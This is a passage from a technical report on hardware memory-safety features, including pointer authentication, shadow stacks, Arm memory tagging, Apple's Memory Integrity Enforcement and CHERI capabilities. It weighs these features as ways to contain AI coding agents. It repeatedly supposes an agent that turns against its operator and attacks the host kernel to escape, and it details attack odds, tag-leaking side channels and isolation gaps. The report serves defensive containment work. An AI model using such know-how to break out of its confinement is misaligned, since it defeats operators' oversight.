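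*LIPPEN* (Iravani, Peri and colleagues, 2026) objects that these fixes hide the result of the check by letting the processor use a forged pointer during speculation, which other speculative attacks could exploit. It proposes encrypting the whole 64-bit pointer instead, so an attacker who wants a pointer to one particular address would have to guess among 2^64 values. A random guess might occasionally decrypt to a usable address, but the attacker could not choose which.

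Qualcomm rejected encryption early in the design of pointer authentication, partly because a readable address lets the processor predict where the program will go next and helps programmers find bugs. Iravani and colleagues argue that the speed advantage is small in practice, and their prototype ran about as fast as pointer authentication. But it is a research prototype on reprogrammable chips, and its security analysis assumes that the kernel, which an agent trying to escape would be attacking, is trustworthy.

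### Intel's shadow stack

Intel's processors protect return addresses without a secret key. When a program calls a function, the processor saves the return address on both the normal stack and a shadow stack that programs cannot write to directly. When the function returns, the processor compares the two copies and raises a fault if they differ, according to the Linux kernel documentation page *Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) Shadow Stack*. Arm has its own version, which a patch on the Linux kernel mailing list documents alongside Intel's.

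| | Pointer authentication | Shadow stack |
|---|---|---|
| Pointers covered | Return addresses, plus any others the software signs | Return addresses only |
| Chance that a forged return address passes | About 2^(−b) | None while the second copy is intact |
| An old, valid return address | Can pass if the context is the same | Fails unless it equals the current one |
| What must stay safe | The keys | The second copy |

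The shadow stack protects return addresses more strongly than pointer authentication does, because it has no check value for an attacker to guess or learn through a timing attack. Its protection is deterministic as long as the attacker cannot change the copy of the return address it holds. The kernel manages the page tables that make the shadow stack read-only, so an attacker who controls those tables could remove the protection.

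A companion feature called indirect branch tracking requires indirect jumps and calls to land on instructions that the compiler has marked. It accepts any marked instruction, including one the program never meant to reach at that moment, and neither feature detects a data-only attack. The slides for Linux Summit NA's *Intel CET* (2026) therefore overstate the protection when they describe the two features together as complete coverage.

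Programs also have to opt in, and on Linux they need a suitable processor, kernel and set of libraries. The 64-bit Linux kernel supports shadow stacks for ordinary programs but not for its own code. Shadow stacks could therefore protect the return addresses of an agent's test runner but not those of the kernel that confines it.

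## What does memory tagging guarantee?

Memory tagging checks writes to memory, so it can stop data-only attacks that pointer authentication misses. For example, when an overlong name changes only a permission byte, memory tagging can catch the write before the program acts on the false permission. Arm announced its Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2018. MTE always catches some errors but catches others only with a certain probability, so an attacker who can keep trying may eventually succeed.

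### Tags on memory and on pointers

MTE divides memory into 16-byte pieces called granules and stores a 4-bit tag for each, so there are 16 possible tags. Pointers carry a tag too, in their top byte. Arm compares the tag on the memory to a lock and the tag in the pointer to a key:

1. A program asks the memory allocator for some memory, and the allocator rounds the size up to whole granules.
2. The allocator chooses a tag, sets it on every granule of the new block, and returns a pointer with the same tag.
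3. Each time the program reads or writes through the pointer, the processor compares the two tags.
4. If they match, the access goes ahead. If they differ, the processor reports a fault, and the operating system normally ends the program.

The 64-byte name buffer from the earlier example takes up exactly four granules. Suppose the program allocated the permission separately and it happens to come directly after the buffer:

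```
                   bytes 0 to 63     byte 64
contents           name buffer       permission
tag on memory      10                7
tag in pointer     10                10
result             write allowed     fault
```

Tagging stops the 65th byte.

For a use after free, the allocator changes the tag when it takes the memory back or hands it out again:

```

memory tag   pointer tag
1. The program allocates a name block.      10           P: 10
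2. The program frees the block.             4            P: 10
3. The allocator reuses the block for a
   permission record.                       7            Q: 7
4. The program writes a name through P.     7            P: 10, fault
```

If the allocator had happened to choose 10 again in step 3, the write would have succeeded.

The allocator does the tagging, so a program's heap, the memory it requests while running, can get this protection without any change to the program. Serebryany (2019) notes in *ARM Memory Tagging Extension and How It Improves C/C++ Memory Safety* that the instructions that set tags can also clear the memory without extra overhead, which removes most errors in which a program reads leftover data.

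### When tagging always catches the error

The guarantee depends on the allocator, the software that chooses the tags. If it never gives neighbouring objects the same tag, an overflow that runs straight past the end of an object always causes a mismatch, however often the attacker tries. Brand (2023), of Google's Project Zero, suggests alternating odd and even tags, which in theory could make such overflows useless to attackers. But this leaves only eight possible tags for each object, so an attacker who can skip the neighbour and reach another object in the same odd or even group has a 1 in 8 chance of a match.

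With random tags, a write that lands on an unrelated object has a 1 in 16 chance of matching that object's tag. An old pointer has the same chance of matching if its memory has since received a new random tag. The chance rises to 1 in 15 if the allocator reserves one tag for its own use. Brand doesn't count random tagging as a solution for any class of heap error, because the protection is only probabilistic.

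*Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (Kaushik, Madhav and colleagues, 2025) reports Microsoft's estimate of how its own memory-safety flaws divide by type. About 13% were overflows into a neighbouring heap object, which tagging can always stop. Another 26% were uses after free and 27% were accesses to more distant heap objects, both of which tagging stops with a probability of about 94%. The remaining third or so were of other types.

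With a better allocator, memory tagging can always catch some uses after free. *Beyond Tag Collision* (2025) describes an allocator that avoids repeating a tag for 16 rounds of reuse, so a pointer to recently freed memory always fails the check. To get the old tag back, an attacker would have to make the program allocate and free memory many times in a controlled pattern.

### Repeated attempts

The chance that at least one attempt passes grows with the number of attempts, as it does with guesses at a pointer authentication code. If the attempts are independent, that chance is 1 − (15/16)^k after *k* attempts.

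| Attempts | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 27.6% |
| 10 | 47.6% |
| 11 | 50.8% |
| 47 | 95.2% |

The attacker is more likely than not to succeed by the eleventh attempt. Brand assumes that a top-level attacker wants an exploit to work about 95% of the time, which would take 47 attempts. 47 guesses at a 16-bit pointer authentication code would succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

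Longer tags would improve detection. *Memory Tagging and how it improves C/C++ memory safety* (2018) calls the 94% detection rate of 4-bit tags "borderline tolerable" and gives 99.6% for 8-bit tags, which take twice as much memory to store. The paper mainly concerns finding bugs, and 94% is plenty for that purpose, because if a thousand users run into the same bug, nearly all of them will produce a crash report.

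The table assumes that the attacker can continue after a fault. If the operator stops the attacker at the first fault, the attacker gets only one attempt and the chance of success stays at 6.3%. Stopping at the third fault allows up to three attempts and raises the chance to 17.6%. If an exploit needs two bad accesses with unrelated tags, both have to match, which has a 1 in 256 chance.

Many systems keep running after the first fault. *Sticky Tags* (Gorter, Kroes and colleagues) lists servers, browsers and the Linux kernel among the programs that can survive failed attacks. By default, Linux responds to many internal errors by ending the process that triggered them and continuing to run. An agent that can start new processes could then try again. Operators can configure Linux to halt the whole machine instead, but then any bug that causes such an error would take the machine down.

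An operator also has to count faults across all its agents. If 100 copies of an agent each make one attempt on separate machines, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.8%, even if every machine shuts down at its first fault. Pausing all the agents after the first fault anywhere would help, provided the attempts don't happen at the same moment.

Such a rule would have to distinguish between programs. A coding agent is supposed to run broken code, so a fault in the program it is testing means little. A tag fault in the host's kernel or hypervisor is much rarer and more worrying. In *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)*, Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that such warnings are a large part of tagging's value. A failed exploit, they note, alerts the victim and shows the software's developer where the bug is.

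### Checking before or after the access

A processor can block a mismatched access or let it happen and report it afterwards. Frascino and Marinas (2020), in *Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in AArch64 Linux*, describe the choices for ordinary programs on Linux:

| Mode | Mismatched read | Mismatched write |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore (the default) | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Asynchronous | Goes ahead, fault reported later | Goes ahead, fault reported later |
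| Asymmetric | Blocked | Goes ahead, fault reported later |
| Synchronous | Blocked | Blocked |

In asynchronous mode the processor records an error by setting a flag, which the kernel normally checks when the program next makes a system call. Noh and colleagues point out that a program needs system calls to affect most things outside itself, so the kernel should usually find the error before the damage spreads. The exceptions are side channels and memory shared with other programs. Asymmetric mode still reports bad writes asynchronously, and writes cause most memory corruption, so it is less useful against attackers than it sounds.

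Brand found ways to exploit the delay and expects that malicious JavaScript in a browser could usually finish an attack before making a system call. The delay is also a problem if the corrupted memory belongs to the kernel, which might act on a false permission before it checks the flag. So asynchronous checking can detect many attacks and make them harder, but only synchronous checking prevents the bad write.

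Programs often ask the kernel to read or write their memory, for instance to load part of a file into a buffer. Frascino and Marinas say that in synchronous mode, the Linux kernel tries to check tags on these accesses but cannot always guarantee it. In asynchronous mode, it doesn't check them at all.

### What the checks cost

Noh and colleagues measured how much memory tagging slows programs on real processors. They ran a standard set of 12 programs with and without heap tagging and compared the running times. A ratio of 1.10 means that a program took 10% longer with tagging.

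| Processor core | Mode | Average | Worst program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 8, fastest | Asynchronous | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Pixel 8, fastest | Synchronous | 1.56 | 6.64 |
| Pixel 8, middle | Asynchronous | 1.18 | 1.82 |
| Pixel 8, middle | Synchronous | 1.23 | 1.83 |
| Pixel 8, low-power | Asynchronous | 1.08 | 1.22 |
| Pixel 8, low-power | Synchronous | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| AmpereOne server | Synchronous | 1.10 | 1.43 |

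The worst slowdown comes from a design choice in the Pixel's fastest core, which must finish checking the tag for one write before it can begin the next. The same program slowed by only 1% on the middle core, so synchronous checking doesn't have to slow programs this much. Ampere confirmed that a flaw in its chip caused the 43% slowdown and said it had fixed it in the next generation.

Synchronous checking slowed a newer set of programs by an average of 3% on AmpereOne and 2% on Apple's M5. One compiler test took 25% longer on AmpereOne and 29% longer on the M5. The M5 spent most of the extra time setting tags for large blocks of memory. When the researchers tagged only blocks under 32 kilobytes, the slowdown on the M5 fell to 8%.

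Servers matter more for containing agents. Kaushik and colleagues, who work for Ampere, tested a fully loaded 192-core machine. With synchronous checking on, video conversion ran about 5% slower and the MySQL database about 4% slower. The web server nginx ran 2% faster, apparently because the checks fetched data early, and three other programs showed no measurable change.

These figures leave out the slowdown from enabling tagging in the chip, which can affect even programs that don't use it. The chip has no way to identify which tags matter, so it must preserve them all. One video test lost nearly 6% of its performance this way and another 5% from the checks, or about 10.5% in total. On a cloud server, tagging would therefore also slow down programs belonging to customers who never asked for it. Ampere's chip stores the tags in memory bits normally used for error correction, while Arm's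 reference design sets aside about 3% of all memory for them.

Memory tagging slows programs more when they write a lot. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) tested a server that has only synchronous mode and found that reads stayed efficient while writes slowed down more.

None of these server tests measured a kernel that checks tags on its own memory, so the public figures don't show how much tagging would slow the part of a server that confines an agent. Noh and colleagues, sensibly for their purpose, stopped the processor from checking tags on the kernel's untagged memory, which cut the worst slowdown of the memory store Memcached from 40% to about 5%.

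### Learning the tags

The 1 in 16 chance applies only if the attacker doesn't know the tags. Brand warned in 2023 that random tags could not be a firm barrier wherever an attacker can build a side channel from speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions in advance. PACMAN exploited the same behavior. Project Zero had looked for such a leak in MTE hardware and had not found one, but two research teams later did.

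Gorter and colleagues showed on a Samsung Galaxy S22 and a Google Pixel 8 Pro that attackers could learn whether a pointer's tag matched the memory's tag without causing a fault. In *TikTag*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) recovered tags on Pixel 8 phones in less than four seconds with a success rate above 95%, and used them to bypass tagging in Chrome and the Linux kernel.

Android's security team accepted the problem as a hardware flaw in the Pixel 8 and decided to address it in Android's use of tagging. Chrome's team chose not to fix it because the affected part of the browser was never meant to keep tags secret. Kim and colleagues partly agreed with Chrome's decision, since Chrome did not enable its tagging defence by default.

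Arm said it had never expected tags to be secret from software in the same memory space. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Arm added that the probabilistic protection is "not designed to be a full solution against an interactive adversary". A coding agent that turned against its operator would be such an adversary.

Comparing several kinds of attack, Brand expected attackers to learn tags easily from JavaScript running in a browser, but thought this would probably be impossible in most cases for someone who can only send a single malicious message to a phone. An agent with a command line is much closer to the first case. Ekberg and Asokan (2022) also point out that random tagging is not secure against an attacker who can already read and write memory anywhere.

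Gorter and colleagues propose an allocator, StickyTags, that doesn't rely on keeping tags secret. It groups objects of similar size and gives them the tags 0 to 15 in a fixed, repeating order. The next object with the same tag is always 16 places away, so an overflow has to jump over 15 objects before it can pass the check. For the smallest objects, that makes a guard zone of 240 bytes on each side. Even an attacker who knows every tag can't get through this zone.

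StickyTags adds an average overhead of at most about 4% on standard programs, partly because it sets each tag only once. It fully stopped seven of the eight real overflow vulnerabilities in the paper's tests. But it doesn't protect against use after free, because a new object in the same place gets the same tag as the old one. An operator who chooses fixed tags gets a stronger guarantee against overflows but needs another defence against use after free.

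### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple decided that the original MTE was too weak to use as a defence while programs run, so it worked with Arm on an enhanced version, EMTE, which Arm released in 2022. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how the company combines EMTE with its own allocators and with measures to keep tags secret. Apple introduced this combination, called Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), with the iPhone 17, and its M5 computer chips also support it.

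The allocators act first, by sorting objects by type (what the program uses them for) and keeping different groups of types on different pages of memory. In the name and permission example, the allocator could place names in one group and permission records in another. It would then not reuse a freed name block for a permission record, so a write through the old pointer would not overwrite one.

These pages are 16 kilobytes each, which is too large to separate small objects within a group, so EMTE covers those objects. The allocator gives neighbouring objects different tags and changes an object's tag when it reuses the memory. Apple uses only synchronous checking because it considers the delay in asynchronous mode an opening for attackers. Tagging only the small objects reduces overhead.

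EMTE checks accesses to untagged memory, which the original MTE did not. Global variables, which often hold a program's settings, are usually untagged. Under the original MTE, an attacker with an overflow in tagged memory could therefore target a global variable without matching a tag. Apple says that EMTE blocks this unless the attacker knows the tag of the region where the access starts. The feature list in QEMU's *Implement FEAT_MTE4* seems to call this check "canonical tag checking". The list also has an option to check only writes, which would leave unauthorised reads undetected.

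The items on that list don't make the tags longer, so within a group of similar objects, a random match should still happen about once in 16 tries. They do change how useful a match is, since the attacker reaches another object of a similar type, and how many times the attacker can try before the program crashes.

Apple takes several measures to keep the tags secret. A separate component that guards the page tables also protects the tags, and Apple says even a compromised kernel cannot easily get at them. Apple also frequently reseeds the random-number generator that picks tags, so that attackers cannot predict the next one. When Apple's kernel accesses memory for an app, it follows the same tag rules as the app, which Linux cannot always guarantee.

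In response to StickyTags and TikTag, Apple says its processors never let a tag's value affect speculative execution, so an attacker should have no difference to measure. Apple acknowledges that another speculative weakness, Spectre variant 1, could still reveal tags. It accepts this risk because a complete fix would slow processors too much, and uses a partial fix that limits what each leak can reach. Apple estimates that an attacker would typically need at least 25 separate leaks to exceed a 95% chance of success, unless one of them is related to the bug under attack.

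Apple's attack team worked on MIE from 2020 to 2025 and could not rebuild any of the past attack chains it tried. Apple published the design and its conclusions, but not enough detail for outsiders to repeat the evaluation. Noh and colleagues measured the 2% slowdown on the M5 with a different allocator that tagged every object, because they could not see how Apple's allocator chose its tags. Their figure therefore does not directly measure MIE.

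### What tagging leaves out

A tag applies to a whole allocation. If a program stores the name and the permission as two fields of one record, both have the same tag, so the 65th byte overwrites the permission without a fault. Apple acknowledges that MIE does not stop overflows within one allocation, but says they are extremely rare and that even fewer lead to a complete exploit.

Very small overflows can also go undetected. In Serebryany's example, a 13-byte array occupies a full 16-byte granule, so a write just past its end lands in the last three bytes, which have the same tag. These bytes are usually empty padding, so the write may do no harm. *NanoTag* (2025) calculates that a separate 4-bit tag for every byte would take up a third of physical memory, and proposes a software system to find such errors instead.

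Tagging also misses type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of object as another. Serebryany describes a program that mistakes a secret record for an image and draws it on the screen. Every read stays within the record's bounds and lifetime, so the tags match. Apple's allocators make some confusions less useful to attackers by keeping types apart, but tags alone don't detect them. A logic flaw, such as the missing check that let a browser process gain extra access on Windows, causes no tag mismatch either.

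The protection is also incomplete in programs that don't fully support it. Programmers have to recompile their code before tagging covers local variables on the stack. Some allocators don't support tags, so Kaushik and colleagues had to replace the Redis database's usual one. Other allocators leave large blocks untagged to save time and put an inaccessible page after each one. Linux ignores tag checks in a new program until somebody enables them.

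Arm designed MTE to protect benign programs that process hostile data, and says that it does not address malicious software. An agent that writes its own program can choose the tags in that program's memory or leave the checks off. To contain the agent, the operator needs tagging in the software that the agent might attack, which is the host kernel if the agent runs in a container and the hypervisor if it runs in a virtual machine.

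## What does CHERI guarantee, and what can still fail on a CHERI machine?

Memory tagging has two weaknesses that matter for containment: a wrong pointer's tag can match by chance, and everything inside one allocation has the same tag. CHERI avoids both by replacing each pointer with a capability, which holds an address and the range of memory that a program may reach through it. The processor checks that range on every access. An attacker has no tag or check value to guess, and CHERI's rules also apply to programs that the attacker wrote.

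CHERI dates from 2010. Its researchers first added capabilities to MIPS processors and later to RISC-V and Arm ones. Arm built a prototype, Morello, from one of its server processor designs.

### What a capability contains

On a 64-bit machine, a capability takes up 128 bits, twice as much as an ordinary pointer, plus one bit that the hardware keeps elsewhere. Watson, Moore and colleagues (2019), in *An Introduction to CHERI*, describe its parts:

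| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Address, 64 bits | The location the program is pointing at |
| Bounds | The lowest and highest addresses the capability covers |
| Permissions | Whether the program may use it to read data, write data, run code, or load and store other capabilities |
| Object type | Whether the capability is sealed, which makes it temporarily unusable |
| Validity tag, 1 bit, kept separately | Whether the 128 bits are a real capability or just data |

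Storing the bounds as two full addresses would take another 128 bits, so the processor compresses them in a format similar to floating point. Small objects still get exact bounds, but the bounds of a large object must fall on multiples of a power of two that grows with the object's size. The allocator pads large objects so that a capability for one doesn't cover part of its neighbour.

The validity tag prevents forgery. Each 16 bytes of memory has a one-bit tag, which adds about 0.8% to storage. Programs cannot address the tags. If a program copies a capability with the right instruction, the tag is copied too. If it writes ordinary data over any part of a capability, the processor clears the tag. A later attempt to use those bits as a pointer causes a trap, an error that stops the program and hands control to the operating system. An attacker who learns all 128 bits of a capability and writes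 them elsewhere as data therefore can't use the copy as a pointer, because it has no valid tag.

When the machine starts, the firmware receives capabilities to all of memory. It passes narrower ones to the boot loader, which passes narrower ones still to the hypervisor or operating system, and so on down to individual programs. Every capability in a program derives from the ones the firmware received at startup.

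Spatial protection slows programs mainly because capabilities are larger than ordinary pointers. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* found that Morello loaded capabilities as fast as ordinary integers, but that its caches held only half as many capabilities as ordinary pointers. Programs that mostly follow pointers from one object to the next therefore slow down the most.

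### A worked example

Suppose a program allocates a 64-byte buffer for a user record and gets a capability R that covers all of it. A helper function has to fill in the name, a 16-byte field. The program derives a second capability, N, which covers only that field, and passes N to the function.

```
byte        0 to 15     16 to 31    32            33 to 63
contents    account     name        permission    other data
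R covers    yes         yes         yes           yes
N covers    no          yes         no            no
```

The function holds N and nothing else:

| What the function tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Write 16 bytes starting at byte 16 | Allowed |
| Write a 17th byte, at byte 32 | Trap, and the permission keeps its value |
| Write 8 bytes at once starting at byte 28 | Trap, because the last four would be outside |
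| Read byte 15 | Trap |
| Move N's address to byte 40 without using it | Allowed, since C programs often do this, but any access there traps |
| Widen N to cover bytes 0 to 63 | No usable capability results |
| Write R's 128 bits into memory as numbers | The tag stays clear, so the copy is useless |

Memory tagging would have missed the 17th byte.

Widening fails because a program can make a capability only by deriving it from an existing one, and the instruction that sets new bounds checks them against the old ones. If the new bounds reach further, the processor raises an error or clears the tag on the result, depending on the design. Changing the bounds directly in memory also clears the tag. A derived capability can therefore never have more authority than its source, a rule that CHERI's designers call monotonicity. The function can get R back only if other code gives it R or leaves R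 where the function can load it through N.

All this depends on software setting narrow bounds. CHERI compilers for C normally set bounds around whole objects rather than each field, because some C programs deliberately use a pointer to a field to reach the rest of the record that contains it. A programmer who wants the protection in the example must turn on a stricter setting. If the allocator or compiler makes a capability too wide, the processor will enforce the wrong bounds.

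Errors inside the bounds also get through, such as type confusion, or a kernel that checks the wrong permission before opening a file.

The spatial guarantee is still valuable for the layers that confine an agent. CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD for CHERI machines, can run with a kernel in which every pointer is a capability. If an agent tried to overflow a kernel object to reach the record of what it may do, the overflow would trap on the first byte outside the object, every time. Watson and colleagues describe a related protection for system calls. When a program asks the kernel to fill a buffer, the kernel can use the program's own capability to that buffer, so it cannot write past the end even though it has the authority to write almost anywhere.

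### Sealing and compartments

A program can seal a capability before giving it to code that should keep it but not use it. No code can change a sealed capability or access memory through it until code with the matching authority unseals it. For instance, a library might give its caller a sealed capability to the library's own records, which the caller could only hand back on the next call.

Sealing makes it possible to divide one program into compartments, parts that can reach only the memory and functions they have explicitly received. A compartment must be able to call another one without gaining the other's access. One way works like this:

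1. The calling compartment holds two sealed capabilities, one for the other compartment's code and one for its data.
2. It runs a special instruction that checks that both have the same object type.
3. The processor unseals both and jumps to the entry point in the code capability.
4. The other compartment now runs with access to its own data. The caller never held that data capability in usable form and could not choose a different place to enter.

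Compartments do roughly the same job as separate processes, with different costs and different ways to fail.

| | Separate processes | Compartments in one process |
|---|---|---|
| What separates them | Page tables, which the kernel fills in | The capabilities that each one holds |
| What they can share directly | Whole pages | A chosen range of bytes |
| How control passes between them | Through the kernel | By a special instruction, without the kernel |
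| What can end the separation | An error in the kernel or its tables | The same, or one broad capability in the wrong place |

Compartments could make it practical to split up Chrome's shared network process. An agent's harness could likewise put its image decoder in one compartment and its access tokens in another, so that a malicious image could not reach the tokens. Code with ordinary pointers can also run in a compartment. The processor then checks every memory access the code makes against one default capability, which confines the code as a whole but doesn't protect its objects from each other.

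### What the Morello proof covers

CHERI's researchers used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove for Morello that no sequence of instructions can create authority. Testing can show only that a processor rejects the attacks somebody thought of. According to a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's security researchers, code can obtain only authority that it could derive from what it already holds, until control passes to another domain, such as the kernel or another compartment.

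The proof first shows that any capability an instruction puts in a register derives legally from the capabilities the instruction was given, and that every memory access is authorised by a capability with suitable bounds and permissions. Let A₀ be the set of capabilities that some code can reach or derive at the start, and Aₖ the set after *k* instructions. These two facts mean that no instruction can enlarge the set, so Aₖ₊₁ ⊆ Aₖ, and therefore Aₖ ⊆ A₀ however long the code runs.

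This argument holds for any code, whether it is a buggy image decoder or a program that an agent wrote specifically to escape. Pointer authentication and memory tagging have no comparable guarantee, since both assume that the protected program may have bugs but is not malicious.

Most of the work came from the size of the processor's definition. Arm's 62,000-line specification of Morello's instructions became 210,000 lines in Isabelle, including hypervisor instructions and address translation rules. The main proof took two people about 24 person-months, after 23 person-months of preparation. They worked while Arm was still designing the chip and found three errors in the specification that would have broken the guarantee. Arm fixed all three before manufacturing the chip.

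The proof covers Morello's specification, which a chip might not follow, and the team says explicitly that it did not prove Morello itself secure. The specification does not describe timing or power use, so the proof cannot address side channels. The proof considers a single processor core executing instructions in order, and it assumes that no debugger is attached and that software has disabled the privileged instructions that create capabilities from nothing. One step relies on the result of a separate automatic solver, and nobody has verified the translation of Arm's specification into Isabelle.

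Two other limits matter more for an agent. Capabilities use virtual addresses, which the kernel's page tables map to physical memory, and the proof assumes that this mapping stays fixed. If the kernel maps the wrong page into a program, the program's existing capabilities can give it access to that page, so the code that manages page tables remains in the trusted computing base. The guarantee also applies only until control passes to another domain, which happens at every system call, and an agent's program can make millions of those. The theorem therefore does not rule out the kernel returning a capability to the agent that it should have kept.

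*Morello-Cerise* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), a later proof, deals with encapsulation, which involves more than one domain. In its example, trusted code can change a variable that malicious code should not be able to access.

### Why freed memory is harder

A capability's bounds limit which memory a program can access through it, but not for how long. If the earlier use-after-free example ran on a CHERI machine without further measures, the old pointer P would still have its tag and its bounds would still cover the reused memory, so a write through P would change the new permission record.

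To prevent this, something has to cancel P and every copy of it. The program may have stored copies in other objects or in registers, and the kernel may hold one for an unfinished system call. Older capability machines looked up each capability in a central table, so deleting one entry cancelled every copy. *PICASSO* (Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues, 2026) explains that CHERI's designers left out such a table because checking it would slow down every memory access. Cancelling a capability, known as revocation, therefore means searching for every copy of it.

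CheriBSD does the search in batches, with a system called Cornucopia Reloaded:

1. The program frees a block, and the allocator puts the block in quarantine, where nobody can reuse it.
2. When the quarantine reaches a set size, typically a quarter of the heap, the system scans the program's memory and clears the tag of every capability that points into quarantined blocks.
3. The allocator makes the blocks available again.

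P stops working before the permission record is created, and this part of the guarantee is deterministic. Between the first and second steps, P still works, but it reaches only the old block, which no new object occupies yet, so it cannot corrupt a permission record. It can still read whatever the program left there, and the underlying bug stays hidden.

The scans slow down programs that allocate memory often. Gülmez and colleagues tested omnetpp, a network simulator that allocated memory about 130 million times during the run. Cornucopia scanned its memory 2,792 times, and the program took 3.7 times as long on a single core, or 1.9 times as long when a second core did the scanning.

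### PICASSO, PoisonCap and FRESCO

Three designs from 2026 try to stop access at the moment the program frees the memory.

PICASSO brings back a small part of the central table. Each heap allocation gets one of 2²¹ (about two million) identifiers, which every capability to that allocation carries. A 256-kilobyte table holds one bit per identifier. Freeing a block changes its bit, and from then on the processor rejects every capability with that identifier. The allocator can therefore reuse the memory at once, and scans are needed only when identifiers run low. Running omnetpp took 130 million allocations, enough to use up all the identifiers 62 times. Because each scan recovered only about 80% of them, PICASSO had to scan 76 times.

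*PoisonCap* (Wang, Rugg and colleagues, 2026) marks the freed memory instead of the pointers. When a program frees an object, the allocator fills its memory with "poison" values, each of which records the object's bounds. Ordinary code cannot forge these values because they rely on the validity tag. The processor blocks access to the poisoned memory through any capability no wider than the recorded bounds, but allows access through one that covers a larger region.

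That exception is useful because many programs take a large block from the system's allocator and divide it up themselves. The PostgreSQL database and the Apache web server do this, and both have had use-after-free flaws inside such blocks. The program frees a small piece without notifying the system's allocator, so Cornucopia does not revoke capabilities to it. With poison values, the program's own allocator can keep using the large block while old capabilities to the freed piece stop working. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with one of the SQLite database's allocators.

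PoisonCap can also catch programs that read new memory before writing to it. Microsoft analysed its own patched flaws and found that CHERI's spatial and temporal protection would have covered over 55%, and that reads of uninitialised memory made up another 12%. But some existing CheriBSD software fails when PoisonCap's check for these reads is on, for example because it copies the unused part of a buffer, so the check remains optional.

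*FRESCO* (Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) extends PICASSO's method to the stack. A function's local variables stop existing when it returns, but pointers to them can survive. FRESCO gives the stack pointer a fresh identifier for each function call and cancels it on return. Functions return far more often than programs free memory, so two million identifiers would soon run out. The compiler therefore works out which functions could let a pointer to a local variable escape and gives identifiers only to those. FRESCO also divides memory into segments, each with its own two million identifiers.

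| | Cornucopia Reloaded | PICASSO | PoisonCap | FRESCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Quarantine and scan | An identifier in each pointer | Markers in freed memory, with quarantine and scan | PICASSO's identifiers, for stack frames too |
| Old pointer stops working | Before reuse | When freed | When freed | When freed, or when the function returns |
| Heap | Yes | Yes | Yes, including memory that programs divide up themselves | Yes |
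| Stack | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reads of uninitialised memory | No | No | Optional, heap only | Only leftover capabilities |
| Extra time, standard programs | 11% | 5% | No more than Cornucopia with memory clearing | 4% |
| Extra memory, standard programs | 34% | 8% | No overall figure | 18% |
| Extra time, SQLite | 11% | 8% | No comparable figure | 10% |

FRESCO covers more than PICASSO but has a slightly lower average slowdown on the standard programs. The difference comes largely from omnetpp, where better bookkeeping for the identifiers reduced the slowdown from 38% to 15%, and the segments reduced it further to 11%. Other programs slow down more with FRESCO because it protects the stack. PostgreSQL handled 13.8% fewer transactions with FRESCO and 6.2% fewer with PICASSO. In a test of gRPC, software that lets programs call each other over a network, throughput fell by 16.7% with FRESCO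 and 2.9% with PICASSO.

These percentages come from prototypes on reprogrammable chips that run at 25 megahertz with one or two cores, so they are better for comparing the designs than for predicting how much performance a server would lose. PoisonCap's figure also uses a different baseline. It shows that writing poison values adds no overhead compared with overwriting freed memory with zeros, which a careful allocator should do anyway, but it excludes the overhead of the scans.

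PICASSO, PoisonCap and FRESCO all caught the relevant errors in the Juliet test suite, a US government collection of small faulty programs. Default Cornucopia caught none of the suite's use-after-free cases, because those programs use the freed memory before the allocator reuses it. All three designs still have gaps. PICASSO's prototype can speculatively perform a read before its check finishes. PoisonCap cancels a forbidden write without reporting it, and a read immediately afterwards may still return the cancelled value. FRESCO doesn't detect when a pointer outlives a block of code inside a function that is still running.

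*CHERI-D* (Wang, Rugg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fourth method, which stores an 8-bit identifier next to each object. A program can reuse the same memory 254 times before the allocator has to quarantine it, but the method covers only objects smaller than a page.

The more serious gap for containing agents is that this work protects ordinary programs rather than the kernel. The PoisonCap and CHERI-D papers both leave protecting the kernel's own memory to future work, and the tests of PICASSO and FRESCO also used ordinary programs. CHERI can stop overflows in the kernel that confines an agent, but the published designs have not yet been shown to stop use-after-free errors there.

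### Capabilities in the wrong place

The Morello theorem shows that code cannot create authority, but it does not rule out other software leaking authority to that code. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, 2026) looks for such leaks between compartments. It assumes that an attacker controls one library inside a larger program, perhaps because a supplier was compromised, and wants data belonging to the rest of the program.

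They found four classes of weakness. All four worked on Morello Linux, and two worked on CheriBSD with its defences turned on.

| Weakness | Morello Linux | CheriBSD | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's library loader returns a record containing broad capabilities | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Seal the record |
| Freed heap memory still contains capabilities when another compartment receives it | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Clear memory when programs free it, or use separate allocators |
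| Capabilities remain on a stack that compartments share | Vulnerable | Protected | Give each compartment its own stack |
| A compartment keeps a capability to memory it has freed | Vulnerable | Protected | Revoke it, as Cornucopia does |

In a demonstration on CheriBSD, a malicious library read a private encryption key belonging to the main program without forging or widening any capability. It used valid capabilities that the loader had leaked by mistake. A leaked capability can expose more than the region it covers, because the attacker may be able to load further capabilities stored there. A compartment can reach everything accessible through such chains, and developers have no simple way to see how far they extend.

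Guzairov and colleagues blame the operating systems, compilers and library loaders, not the CHERI architecture. That is consistent with the theorem, but an operator still has to run some operating system. They also describe compartments as still under development and call CheriBSD's defences effective, though its separate stacks remain experimental. The PoisonCap paper acknowledges the finding about freed memory and says that CHERI's research allocators did not clear memory, presumably for speed, although clearing it is best practice. Poison values would serve the same purpose because they prevent anyone from reading the old contents.

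The attacks crossed compartments within one process but did not reach other processes or the kernel, so an agent in its own process or virtual machine would still face the usual barriers. The analysis left out attacks that go directly through system calls. A compartment that can make any system call may be able to gain access through the kernel that its capabilities don't give it, so an operator who puts agent-written code in a compartment also needs to filter its system calls.

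### Speculative execution

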